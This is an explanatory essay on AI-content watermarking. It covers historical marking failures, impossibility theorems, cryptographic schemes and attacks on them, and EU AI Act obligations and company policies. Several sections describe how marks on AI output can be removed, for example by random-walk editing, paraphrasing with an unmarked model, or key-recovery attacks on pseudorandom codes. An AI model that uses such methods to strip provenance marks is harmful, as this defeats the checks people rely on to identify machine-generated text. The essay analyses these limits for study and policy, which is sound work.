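Ross Anderson applied the lesson of the cash machines to hidden marks. By the late 1990s several companies were selling invisible watermarks for pictures and music, meant to show who owned a work or which customer had leaked it. Anderson and two Cambridge colleagues tried to break them. In *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998) wrote that most attacks on deployed cryptography had exploited loopholes found by accident, and that "we cannot expect copyright marking systems to be any different".

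### The argument

On this view, marking schemes will mostly fail in operation, through leaked keys, careless software and skipped checks, before anyone needs to defeat the hidden pattern. The argument is that deployed cryptography has mostly failed in operation, and that marking schemes are deployed by similar organisations under similar pressures. Petitcolas and colleagues stated the conclusion and the premise about cryptography, but left the premise about organisations implicit.

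Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of RSA, said in a 2003 lecture that cryptography is "typically bypassed, not penetrated" (Kabay, 2004, *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography*). He said he knew of no major security failure in which hackers had relied on heavy cryptanalysis, though the Flame malware has since provided an example. Lost and leaked keys are still common. GitGuardian (2026), a security company, found that leaked private keys compromise four to five thousand certificates every year. Even the International Association for Cryptologic Research lost an encryption key and had to cancel an election, as Walsh recounts in *Key Management Is 90% of the Problem*.

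The premise about organisations is weaker. Hundreds of banks ran their own cash-machine security, many without equipment to guard their keys, whereas most marked AI content comes from a handful of companies that can afford specialists. That should mean fewer careless operators, but Sony and Microsoft could afford specialists too and still made mistakes. With so few keys covering so much content, one mistake affects billions of files.

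In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models* (2024), Gleichauf and Geer draw on the history of computer security to argue mainly that an operational failure in AI text watermarking would be severe. In a public-key system, trust runs down from a root key that the issuer usually keeps offline, so a thief who gets a lower key compromises only what lies beneath it. A watermark depends on a single shared secret, so a leak casts doubt on every mark the provider has ever made. They take the secret to be the algorithm. Google has published its text watermarking algorithm and keeps only the key secret, but the argument applies equally to a key. They also worry that a failure could go unnoticed, because anyone verifying a mark has to ask the company that made it, which may itself have been breached. These are good reasons to fear a leak, but they don't show that leaks will be more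 common than design failures.

### The picture mark in Photoshop

Petitcolas and colleagues gave the example of PictureMarc, then the most widely used picture-marking product, which came bundled with Photoshop and Corel Draw. Each customer who paid its maker, Digimarc, got an ID and a two-digit password. The IDs were public and there are only 100 two-digit passwords, so anyone could have found a customer's password by trial and error. In August 1997, somebody anonymously posted an attack that avoided guessing by using a debugger, a tool for inspecting software as it runs, to disable the password check.

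After that, anyone with a copy of the program could mark pictures as if they were any other customer. Someone who studied the program more closely could also replace the owner's ID in a picture that was already marked, or change its label from adult to general content. The attacker needed some programming skill but no understanding of how the mark worked.

PictureMarc fits the pattern of attackers bypassing the algorithm, but it isn't clearly a failure of practice if that means someone departed from the specification. Digimarc chose to use two-digit passwords and to check them on the customer's own computer, and the attack worked on software that was running as intended. Petitcolas and colleagues' term "implementation" covers bad design around the algorithm as well as bad operation. The view that marking schemes will fail in practice first is much easier to defend if "practice" includes both.

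The same paper gives a clearer example, the copy-control system that Sony and Philips introduced for digital audio tape in the 1980s. The system put a flag in each recording so that a machine would not copy a copy. It failed because some manufacturers built machines that ignored the flag.

Most of the 1998 paper, though, is about attacks on the marks themselves. The group wrote a free program called StirMark, which distorts an image about as much as printing and scanning it would. The changes are nearly invisible, but they disrupted most of the marking systems then on sale. Petitcolas and Anderson (1998), in *Weaknesses of copyright marking systems*, scored six products from 0 to 20 on how well their marks survived changes to five test pictures. Digimarc's product and one rival got the top score for cropping and filtering, but all six got zero against the newer version of StirMark.

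The founding paper for the practice view also contains strong evidence against it. Petitcolas and colleagues admitted that PictureMarc's marks were weak anyway, since StirMark could remove them, and they left open whether any marking scheme could resist a distortion chosen to defeat it. They expected no general solution, but thought that practical schemes were probably feasible for most real applications.

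Their evidence covers two kinds of attack. The attack on the password forged marks through the software, while StirMark removed marks using only the picture.

### The music industry's public test

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, planned players that would check songs for a watermark before accepting them. In September 2000 it invited the public to break six candidate technologies, four of them watermarks, in about three weeks. For each watermark, entrants got a two-minute clip with and without the mark, plus a marked clip of another song. They had to make the mark in that last clip undetectable without audibly damaging the music, and an online checker tested the results. SDMI supplied no documentation and no software for adding or detecting marks.

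A team from Princeton, Rice and elsewhere beat all four watermarks. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, describes how the team did it with ordinary signal processing. Comparing marked and unmarked versions of the same song showed what the marking process had added. One scheme added pairs of echoes with delays too short for listeners to hear them as echoes, and changed the delays fifty times a second. The delays followed a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 steps, which was apparently the secret key. The team then knew enough to search for a patent and found one that seemed to cover the scheme. Two other schemes left visible traces at particular frequencies. The team removed the fourth mark by slightly warping the timing of the music, a method that came from studying the echoes.

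No one had leaked a key or skipped a step, so these were design failures, and the episode counts against the view that practice fails first. A defender of that view could reply that secrecy was itself bad practice. Cryptographers have held since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that security should depend on keeping the key secret, not the method. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, had recently said that designers should publish any hiding scheme meant for wide use, as they do with commercial ciphers. But publishing the four SDMI schemes would have exposed their weaknesses sooner without removing them.

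The result has limits. Some disputed whether the altered clips still sounded good enough, although both attacks on one of the schemes passed SDMI's listening tests. More importantly, a contest over sound files can reveal only design failures, because it doesn't test whether people lose keys or misconfigure servers. The StirMark scores have the same bias. The one clear operational failure was in the contest itself, where the checker for a fifth technology, meant to authenticate CDs, rejected even the correct answers that SDMI had supplied. The team reported the fault, but SDMI never repaired it.

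The team gave up the prize money because accepting it meant signing away the right to discuss the findings. In April 2001, SDMI's lawyer warned them that disclosure could lead to action under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. The team did not present *Reading Between the Lines* in Pittsburgh that month as planned, but the paper came out at a computer security conference later that year.

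### The survivor objection

The mathematics in deployed cryptography has a good record partly because years of public attack weed out bad designs before deployment. Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, compared this with medicine, where doctors wait for years of testing before they adopt a new drug. When designs that survive this process fail, the cause is usually how they are operated.

The share of failures that are operational depends heavily on whether public attack eliminates flawed schemes first. Suppose designers propose 100 schemes, 60 have a serious flaw, and one operator in five carelessly loses the key. If public attack eliminates the 60 flawed schemes, 8 of the remaining 40 fail, all through operation. Otherwise, the 60 flawed schemes fail by design and the same 8 fail in operation, so operation accounts for about 12% of failures even though operators are just as careless.

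Older ciphers support this to some extent. The lecture slides *How Cryptosystems Are Really Broken* say that mathematical cryptanalysis had a major effect on the Second World War, through its use against Enigma and the Japanese cipher Purple, but that such techniques cannot break modern systems.

AI watermarks have gone through very little of this weeding. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) said that the field of cryptographic watermarks for AI content was only a couple of years old and that it was not yet clear that any scheme would be practical to deploy.

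Petitcolas and colleagues gave a partial answer in their 1998 paper when they said that attackers rarely used cryptanalysis "even against systems that were vulnerable to it". If so, the filter can't be the whole explanation, because unfiltered systems also failed in operation first. Attackers take the easiest route, so a weak design can last for years if the password check is even weaker. PictureMarc's marks were easy to remove, for example, but the first attack to appear on the internet targeted the password.

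I expect this view to hold for forgery but not for removal. To forge a mark, an attacker usually needs a secret or the program that applies the mark, and the easiest way to get either is often through someone's carelessness. A person who only wants to remove a mark already has the marked file. With StirMark, that person needed no key or cooperation from the maker, so exploiting an operational mistake would not have been easier.

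The practice view could become right once public attacks have eliminated the weak watermarks. Petitcolas and colleagues expected marking to develop as cryptography had, with each round of attacks leading to more robust schemes. *Why Watermarking is Nonsense* (2004) calls that progress an illusion. It argues that newer watermarks survive more attacks because they protect all versions close to the marked object, but an attacker can use any version that is still valuable, however far it is from the original. If that argument, which leads to the impossibility results, is right, years of attacks would leave no sound schemes.

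### Other differences from ciphers

People who send encrypted messages want the encryption to work, but people who hold marked content may want to remove the mark, and they can work on the file at home for as long as they like. This difference weakens the analogy with banks and diplomats, but not with all of cryptography. PlayStation owners who wanted to run unapproved programs were also trying to defeat a check on something they owned, and they succeeded because Sony had reused a number when signing its software. Some holders, such as forgers, want the mark to be there.

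Watermark detection is also statistical, while a signature check is exact. Cox, Doërr and Furon (2006), in *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography*, worked out one consequence for spread-spectrum watermarks, a common older type in which the secret is a sequence of *n* pluses and minuses spread across an image. With a cipher, a guess at the key that is wrong by a single bit is worthless. With this kind of watermark, a guess that gets about 70% of the signs right is enough to remove the mark and leave a good-looking picture. The probability that a random guess is good enough is roughly

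$$P \approx 2^{-0.12\,n}$$

The chance of blindly guessing a close enough match to a sequence of 256 signs is about one in two billion, compared with about one in 10^77 for guessing a 256-bit cipher key. Blind guessing is still impractical for sequences of 1,000 signs or more, but attackers can use the information about the sequence that marked images leak. Cox and colleagues did the calculation for only one type of watermark. The text schemes now in use pass their key through a hash function, so a nearly correct key would not help an attacker, who could still try to estimate the pattern without the key.

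Cox and colleagues concluded that encrypting the hidden message prevents unauthorised people from adding or reading marks but is "absolutely useless against watermark removal". The history of cryptography is therefore a poor guide to how marks will be removed.

### Signed provenance

Most of these objections don't apply to signed provenance. It uses standard hash and signature algorithms that have survived long public attack, and its checks are exact. The C2PA rules built around these algorithms, including what a record must contain and which issuers a program should trust, are much newer, so a design fault there would be less surprising.

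The objection about unwilling holders applies, although C2PA treats removal as out of scope. Gleichauf and Geer point out that once someone removes a document's visible signature, it looks the same as a document that was never signed.

The argument from cryptography's history fits forged records best. A forger has to obtain a signing key, get a certificate from a careless issuer, or make an uncompromised device sign something false. Attackers have done the first two many times with ordinary certificates.

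## The view that watermarks fail in principle

*Why Watermarking is Nonsense* made its case informally, but a proof that secure watermarking is impossible would need a definition of it. *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, by Hopper, Molnar and Wagner, gave one in 2007, when many security researchers thought secure watermarking was "theoretically impossible". It describes an ideal detector that keeps a list of every marked object and reports a mark on anything similar to an object on the list. A real watermarking scheme is *strong* if attackers cannot find an object on which its detector disagrees with the ideal one.

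Whether a strong watermark can exist depends on what counts as similar. For random bit strings, with similarity measured by the number of differing bits, Hopper and colleagues proved that no scheme that alters at most δ bits can push an attacker's chance of success below 1 in 2^(δ+1), which is one in eight when δ is 2. They also constructed an artificial kind of object for which a strong watermark exists. A proof of impossibility must therefore rest on assumptions about the content and what attackers can do with it.

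### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) uses assumptions that suit generative AI. It calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly reducing quality, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edited words.

Quality here means how well an output answers the prompt. If the prompt asks for an essay, the attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the marked essay, because a different essay that would earn the same grade also counts. In symbols, an attacker who holds the prompt *x* and a marked output *y* succeeds by producing a *y′* with

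$$\mathrm{Detect}_k(x,y')=0 \quad\text{and}\quad Q(x,y')\ge Q(x,y)$$

where *k* is the watermark key and *Q* is the quality score. This is a generous definition of success, and much of the theorem's reach comes from it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can judge the quality of an output. Zhang and colleagues think this is realistic because checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one, and the watermarked model can serve as the judge. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality with some fixed probability, and that a long enough series of such changes can lead from any good output to any other.

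The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the quality has not dropped, and repeats. This is a random walk, and it behaves like shuffling cards. One shuffle leaves much of the original order in place, but after enough shuffles the deck's order is almost unrelated to how it started. The number of steps the walk needs to reach this point is its *mixing time*.

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 good answers and the key makes 100 of them count as marked. The model picks its answer from those 100, so the walk starts at a marked answer. If the walk is equally likely to end at any of the 10,000, it ends at an unmarked one 99% of the time. The designer could make more answers count as marked, but the detector would then wrongly flag more text from people who had never used the model.

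The key doesn't help because the attacker chose the editing and judging tools without knowing it. After a long walk, the probability of ending at any given answer depends only on the prompt and those tools. A detector's false positive rate is a promise about any text that someone produced independently of the key, and the attacker's final text is almost exactly that. In the simplest case, where every change preserves quality, the chance of removal is at least

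$$(1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}})(1-\epsilon_{\text{dist}})$$

Here ε_pos is the false positive rate, and ε_dist measures how much the final text still depends on the starting text. Because ε_dist shrinks as the walk gets longer, a detector that rarely flags honest writers must also rarely flag this attacker after a long enough walk.

If only one change in five preserves quality, the attacker needs about five tries per step. The main version of the theorem guarantees a success rate of only about half the maximum, or 45% when the false positive rate is 10%, because its assumptions cover only outputs of at least median quality. An extended version, whose assumptions cover nearly all outputs, guarantees a rate close to the maximum.

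The second assumption fails for some prompts. If the task is to solve a set of equations and print the solution in a fixed format, there is only one good answer, so the walk has no other good answer to move to. But the model also has no choice of words in which to hide a watermark. Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help attackers more than defenders, partly because those models will be better judges.

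### What the experiments covered

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks, including the two-list scheme from Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The marked texts were 200-token news passages generated by Llama 2 7B, a small open model. The attacker used weaker tools and did not know the key. For the two-list scheme, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just under the threshold for a lax 5% false positive rate. Scores for the other two schemes also fell below that threshold.

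GPT-4 compared the passages before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no strong preference. Its scores averaged between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals. The attack also brought the average detection scores of two image watermarks below the threshold. However, Zhang and colleagues called the image results preliminary, and the attacker's image model was not much weaker than the watermarked one.

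These experiments show that the attack can work, but no human judged the quality of the text, and the tests did not include SynthID. Zhang and colleagues also said that the attack was inefficient and that its advantage was its generality.

### Objections to the assumptions

The theorem's proof is sound, so the dispute is about whether real attackers meet its two conditions. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both conditions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025).

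To test whether the walk mixes, they took two different answers to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them for up to 1,000 steps, and asked language models which answer the result had come from. If the walk had mixed, the models would have done no better than guessing. The models identified the right answer in all 4,555 tests, although a few tests needed a stronger model.

To test the quality assumption, the team collected 795 human judgments of edited texts and compared automatic judges with them. The best judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, scored 77% on F1, a measure that combines missed and false approvals. Small errors matter because the attacker relies on the judge at every step. Across three watermarks and seven ways of editing, the attack removed the mark in 26% of cases. Human reviewers thought many of those texts had got worse, and the success rate was about 10% when only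 acceptable texts were counted.

The result on mixing weakens this view less than it seems to, because full mixing guarantees removal but isn't required for it. A story can lose every detectable sign of the watermark and still keep its plot, which links it to the first draft. In this experiment, about a quarter of the walks removed the mark without mixing. The 10% figure is also an average over methods that mostly failed, and an attacker would choose one that works. Sentence-by-sentence rewriting defeated one of the watermarks in 49% of cases, even after human review.

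The objection about quality is stronger, but it may not last. Harel-Canada and colleagues used ten volunteer reviewers and models from 2024 and early 2025. They said cheaper reasoning models might become accurate enough to sustain the attack. Costs are also falling, but one of their methods took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps.

They also raised a problem that better models may not solve. Suppose that *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a request for a story. Any path of small edits between them probably passes through incoherent mixtures, which a strict judge would reject. Good answers may therefore form separate islands. The walk would then stay on the island where it started, and the final text would depend on the key because the starting text did. Larger edits, or a judge that tolerates brief drops in quality, might connect the islands.

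*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that the judge the theorem needs can't exist for program code, because deciding whether an altered program still does its job runs into the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. This rules out a perfect judge, but an attacker with one particular program can often learn enough by testing it, though testing may be slow. The paper also presents another attack that breaks a common type of code watermark, so its objection to the theorem doesn't make those marks safe.

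For images, two papers support opposite views. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) uses information theory to argue that a sufficiently powerful generative edit inevitably destroys a hidden mark. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proves that an attacker who can change an image only by a limited amount does essentially no better than someone who adds random noise about 1.4 times as large. The proof assumes that the attacker can't tell the scheme's pseudorandom secrets from truly random ones.

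The security proof and the view that watermarks fail in principle can both be right, because the proof limits the size of the change, while a generative edit can alter many pixels and still leave a good picture. Zhang and colleagues had said that watermarks might survive if attackers had to stay close to the original. The dispute is then about how much change people will accept to remove a mark, which no theorem can settle.

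### The limit on any detector

In an earlier paper, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved that the accuracy of any detector depends on how different human and machine text are. They measured the difference by *total variation distance* (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

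For accuracy they used the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The share of machine text that a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and averaging that ceiling over all possible false positive rates gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

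If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC for a detector is 0.68. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the lowest possible error rate on an even mix of human and machine text as (1 − TV)/2, which is 40% when TV is 0.2. Catching 90% of machine essays while accusing only 1% of honest students requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people. They found that larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, came closer to human web text on a coarse measure that sorted all tokens into five groups. This is weak evidence about current models, but the bound holds whatever happens to TV.

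A watermark can get around the bound because it deliberately moves machine text away from human text, as Sadasivan and colleagues noted. If marked text has 64% green tokens, as in the two-list scheme's example of 128 out of 200, and human text has 50%, a single token gives a TV of only 0.14 and a best AUROC of 0.63. Over 200 tokens, if the tokens are independent, TV is about 0.96 and the best AUROC is above 0.99.

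More text also makes detection easier when there is no watermark. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the detector receives more independent samples from the same source. This helps in judging an account that has posted hundreds of messages, but much less in judging one short essay.

The bound is therefore a reason to use watermarks, because detectors without them rely on a difference between AI and human writing that may be disappearing. Paraphrasing makes the bound a problem for watermarks again, since the detector must then rely on whatever difference remains between the paraphrased text and human writing.

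### Marks with security proofs

In the two-list scheme, someone without the key may notice that the model favours certain words. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir showed in 2023 that a watermark can avoid this. Their watermark is *undetectable*, meaning that nobody without the key can, in a feasible amount of time, tell the marked model from the unmarked one meaningfully better than by guessing, however many questions they ask it in that time. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) finds that four well-known schemes, including the two-list one, all fail to meet this definition.

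The watermarking scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. But the scheme derives its hidden choices from exact stretches of earlier text, so scattered edits can destroy the watermark.

Christ and Gunn addressed this in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some damage, which is why a scratched CD can still play. Ordinary codes have an obvious structure, but theirs look like random bits to anyone without the secret key. A language model uses these bits to steer its choice of tokens, and an image generator uses them to set the signs of the random noise it starts from.

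In the practical version, the secret is a long list of checks. Each check names a few positions in the string whose bits should add up to an even number. A random string passes about half the checks. The marked string would pass all of them if it had no errors, but the scheme adds some deliberately and later edits add more. If each check covers three positions and 10% of the bits are wrong, about 76% of the checks still pass. Flipping another 10% of the bits at random lowers this to about 63%, which is still far from chance with a thousand checks.

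Longer checks make the key harder to find but the mark more fragile. With ten positions per check, only about 55% of checks pass before any edits. After the same edits, fewer than 51% pass, which is too close to chance to detect with a thousand checks. The length of the output limits how much secrecy and durability the designer can have together.

The security proof assumes that two problems are hard. *Learning parity with noise* (LPN) is the problem of recovering secret bits from many equations about their sums when some of the answers are wrong. *Planted XOR* is the problem of detecting that someone has hidden small groups of rows that cancel out in a large random table of bits. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) calls the LPN assumption well believed and planted XOR "non-standard and relatively unstudied", and offers a variant that relies less on planted XOR in exchange for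 a stronger LPN assumption. For some settings, Christ and Gunn's codes need only a stronger form of the LPN assumption.

### Cryptanalysis of the codes

*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) presented the first concrete attacks on these codes. The attacks apply to the version in which the marking key is public and only the detection key is secret.

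Detecting the watermark without the secret key took as few as 2²² operations, about four million, which a laptop can do easily. Cryptographers usually aim for 2¹²⁸, or 128-bit security. For the image scheme, recovering part of the secret key took less than 2⁴⁶ operations. Another attack exploited keys that the published key-generation method sometimes makes too regular. With the shortest checks, nearly every key for the text scheme had this weakness.

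Removal took more computation. Wang and colleagues proved that the text scheme can't exceed 75-bit security against their removal attack at any code length up to 131,072 bits, and the image scheme stayed below 60 bits. Almost nobody can carry out an attack of 2⁷⁵ operations, and paraphrasing the text would take far less computation.

Wang and colleagues proposed a better key-generation method and safer parameters for some of these problems, but they found no practical repair for removal in text. Reaching 128 bits would take a code longer than 16 million bits, while they assumed that a language model's longest output is about 33,000 tokens. When they tried the text scheme on the DeepSeek model, the original detector couldn't find the mark at all because the model's word choices were too predictable.

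The attacks show that codes short enough for a real text are too short to get much protection from LPN or planted XOR. They don't refute either assumption, since both are claims about how a problem's difficulty grows with its size. The short codes are a design failure, and so are the weak keys, but a revised specification can remove the weak keys.

### The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026

Two AI companies have since refuted a different assumption about hard problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. OpenAI posted its algorithm on 17 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed ten days later with another refutation,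 found by an internal Claude model.

Follow-up papers have worked out some of the consequences. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that a problem gets a faster algorithm if it has a suitable translation into 3-SAT. Several standard graph problems have one, but the paper lists others for which its authors know of none. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) calculates how large an input must be before OpenAI's running-time guarantee beats trying every assignment. For inputs with a bounded number of conditions per variable, that size is a number with more than 300 million digits.

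Those findings concern running times and graph problems. The 3-SAT result alone doesn't show whether the new algorithms weaken LPN or planted XOR, which is a separate question for cryptographers. Some theorists still rely on a related assumption. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026), from November, assumes that learning with errors, a problem related to LPN that uses larger numbers than single bits, remains hard even for very long computations.

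### Are text marks always easy to remove?

In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, written a month before the EU rules took effect, Goedecke (2026) reached a stronger conclusion than the theorem with a simpler argument. He argued that text, unlike an image, has no spare detail in which to hide a signal, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words, and rewording removes it. Even a small model that adds no watermark can reword a passage, and Goedecke expected a free public detector that would let people revise a text until the mark was gone.

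The argument about rewording is good. It requires an unmarked model that writes well enough, or a person patient enough to reword the text by hand, but not a long random walk or a perfect judge of quality. How often rewording removes the deployed watermarks has to be measured.

The prediction about detectors has not come true for text so far, since Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict theirs to approved users. Goedecke also wrote that text watermarking depends on keeping the method obscure, which is not true of Google's published scheme. "Always" and "trivial" also overstate the theorem. Under the theorem, the walk can be very long, and the attacker may end up with a different essay, which doesn't help someone who wants to keep the content of a particular answer.

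The theorem also applies to images, so images differ from text only in degree. Google aims only to make attacks on its image watermark difficult and expensive, which is a weaker goal than the strong watermarking that the theorem rules out.

### Digital signatures

The theorem is about removing watermarks, so it is not an argument against digital signatures. Its attacker ends up with content that carries no mark, whereas forging a signed record requires a valid signature, which random editing cannot produce without the private key. Zhang and colleagues pointed to cryptography as a way to establish where content came from, and thought that in many cases of disinformation the source matters more than whether an AI made the content.

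The walk doesn't help forge a watermark either, because it almost always ends at a text that the detector classifies as unmarked. Researchers have designed text watermarks with proofs that they resist forgery, as in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026), and the theorem does not invalidate those proofs.

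## The view that marks need only work in ordinary use

The attacker in the impossibility theorem edits an essay repeatedly until the watermark is gone. The companies and regulators behind today's marks answer that few people will do this. Most people who paste a chatbot's answer into an email or share a generated picture never think about the mark, so one that survives ordinary handling still identifies most AI content. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* describes the realistic aim as making evasion harder so that checkers can identify most AI content, and predicts that watermarks will be of limited use in high-stakes cases.

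### What the companies promise

On this view, a scheme has not failed when a determined person strips its mark, because the provider never claimed to prevent that. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Google tells developers it did not design its text watermark to directly stop motivated adversaries, and that the mark works less well on factual answers and after heavy rewriting or translation.

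Anthropic says people can get around Claude's watermark by editing "to some extent." It expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it, but adds that it is arguable whether completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is fair when a person replaces every word by hand. It doesn't cover rewriting by a second AI model that adds no watermark, because the result is still entirely AI-generated.

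OpenAI is the most cautious. It calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations", and Rijo quotes its warning that strong performance under ideal conditions "does not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use". Defenders of this view need marks to work only in everyday use, but OpenAI does not promise that for text.

The argument from scale is stronger. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 200,000 came from a marked model. Nine in ten of those posters paste the text unchanged, and the detector finds the mark in 80% of the unchanged posts and in none of the others. It then catches 144,000 of the 200,000, or 72%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 8,000 of the 800,000 unmarked posts, so about one flag in twenty is wrong. The platform can correct its total for both kinds of error:

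$$\text{marked share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

With 15.2% of posts flagged, the formula gives (15.2 − 1) / (72 − 1) = 20%, the true share. A platform that didn't know about the editing and assumed a detection rate of 80% would get 18%, which is good enough to show whether AI posts are becoming more common. Flags on individual posts are much less dependable. If only 10,000 of the million posts came from the marked model, the detector would catch 7,200 and wrongly flag 9,900 other posts, so most of its flags would be false.

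Providers also argue that two kinds of mark are better than one. OpenAI says in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that signed records and watermarks "reinforce each other". This is a good argument for images that have both, but a weaker one for text, because someone who copies a paragraph out of a document leaves any signed record behind. Anthropic lists watermarks for Claude's text and signed records for its files, so a picture that Claude draws has no watermark to identify it once a screenshot removes the signed record.

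### What EU law asks for

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that a machine generated or manipulated it. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", in the wording of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Act does not prescribe a technique. As Hamamoto notes, its explanatory text lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints. The rules exempt very short text, as Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reported, and AI that only assists with standard editing.

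The law requires only what is feasible, and that changes over time. A method that is good enough in 2026 may fall short once someone builds a better one. Because no one can make a mark that resists every determined attacker, the law does not require one, and a provider whose text mark disappears after a thorough rewrite may still comply.

The Code of Practice makes this loose duty more specific. Six independent experts began drafting it in September 2025, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. One section covers providers, and the other covers organisations that publish AI content and must label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest. Hamamoto describes the Code's approach to marking as layered, combining an embedded mark with signed metadata.

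Signing is voluntary, and the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signatories get a recognised way to show that they comply, and the Commission says enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the Code. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, about half of them small or recent companies. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 18 November there were 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. That list does not include xAI, the developer of Grok, but Article 50 applies to companies whether or not they sign.

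The Code also makes failures easier to classify. A signatory that skips a measure it agreed to has failed in practice. If it takes every measure and the marks still don't survive ordinary use, the design is at fault. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can then revise the Code, which it must review at least every two years.

Systems already on the market when the marking duty took effect in August had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

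### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it used one. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the watermark and a detector had been ready for about a year and that people inside the company disagreed about releasing them. Nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed had said they would use the product less if it marked their text.

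OpenAI gave different reasons in public. According to Hamamoto, it said the mark survived small rewording but not translation or a rewrite by another model, so a motivated person could easily remove it. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to help them write in a language that isn't their own. It put images and audio first because it saw more risk of deception there.

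By October 2026 the law had changed, and OpenAI presented textGrain as a response to the AI Act. OpenAI had backed the Code the day after its publication, in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), while asking that the Code stay flexible enough to reflect the limits of current techniques.

Of the three reasons for waiting, the technical one still holds, since OpenAI's own tests show that rewording defeats textGrain. The company has responded to the worry about stigma only by restricting who can use the detector. The commercial reason has weakened most, because the same duty now applies to OpenAI's competitors in the EU. OpenAI says that starting with the EU gives it room to learn from real-world use, but it may also have started there because its rivals must mark text there too.

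textGrain does reduce the watermark's effect on the output. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, interviewed textGrain's first author, Xiang Li, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania. Like SynthID's tournament, textGrain leaves each word's average probability unchanged, but any single key makes the choice less random. In Li's example, a key tilts an even choice between "warm" and "cold" to 70/30.

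The loss can be measured as entropy, in bits. If the mark turns an even choice between two words into a 70/30 choice, entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.88, so the mark has used 0.12. Some earlier schemes used all of it, because the key and the preceding words completely determined the next word, and a user who asked the same question repeatedly would see less variety. With textGrain, the designer limits how much entropy the mark may use. On standard benchmarks, OpenAI found no practically meaningful loss of quality in its Astra model. This helps people reading ChatGPT's answers but doesn't make the mark harder to remove.

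Li also warned that settings tuned on English need recalibrating for Chinese, because the languages differ in vocabulary and statistics. The same is probably true, to varying degrees, of the EU's 24 official languages, so English detection rates may be a poor guide to detection in ordinary use in Finnish or Greek.

### The Commission's study

In May 2026 the Commission published an outside assessment of text marking that it had paid for. The assessment, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), by a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, rates five families of methods on five-point scales.

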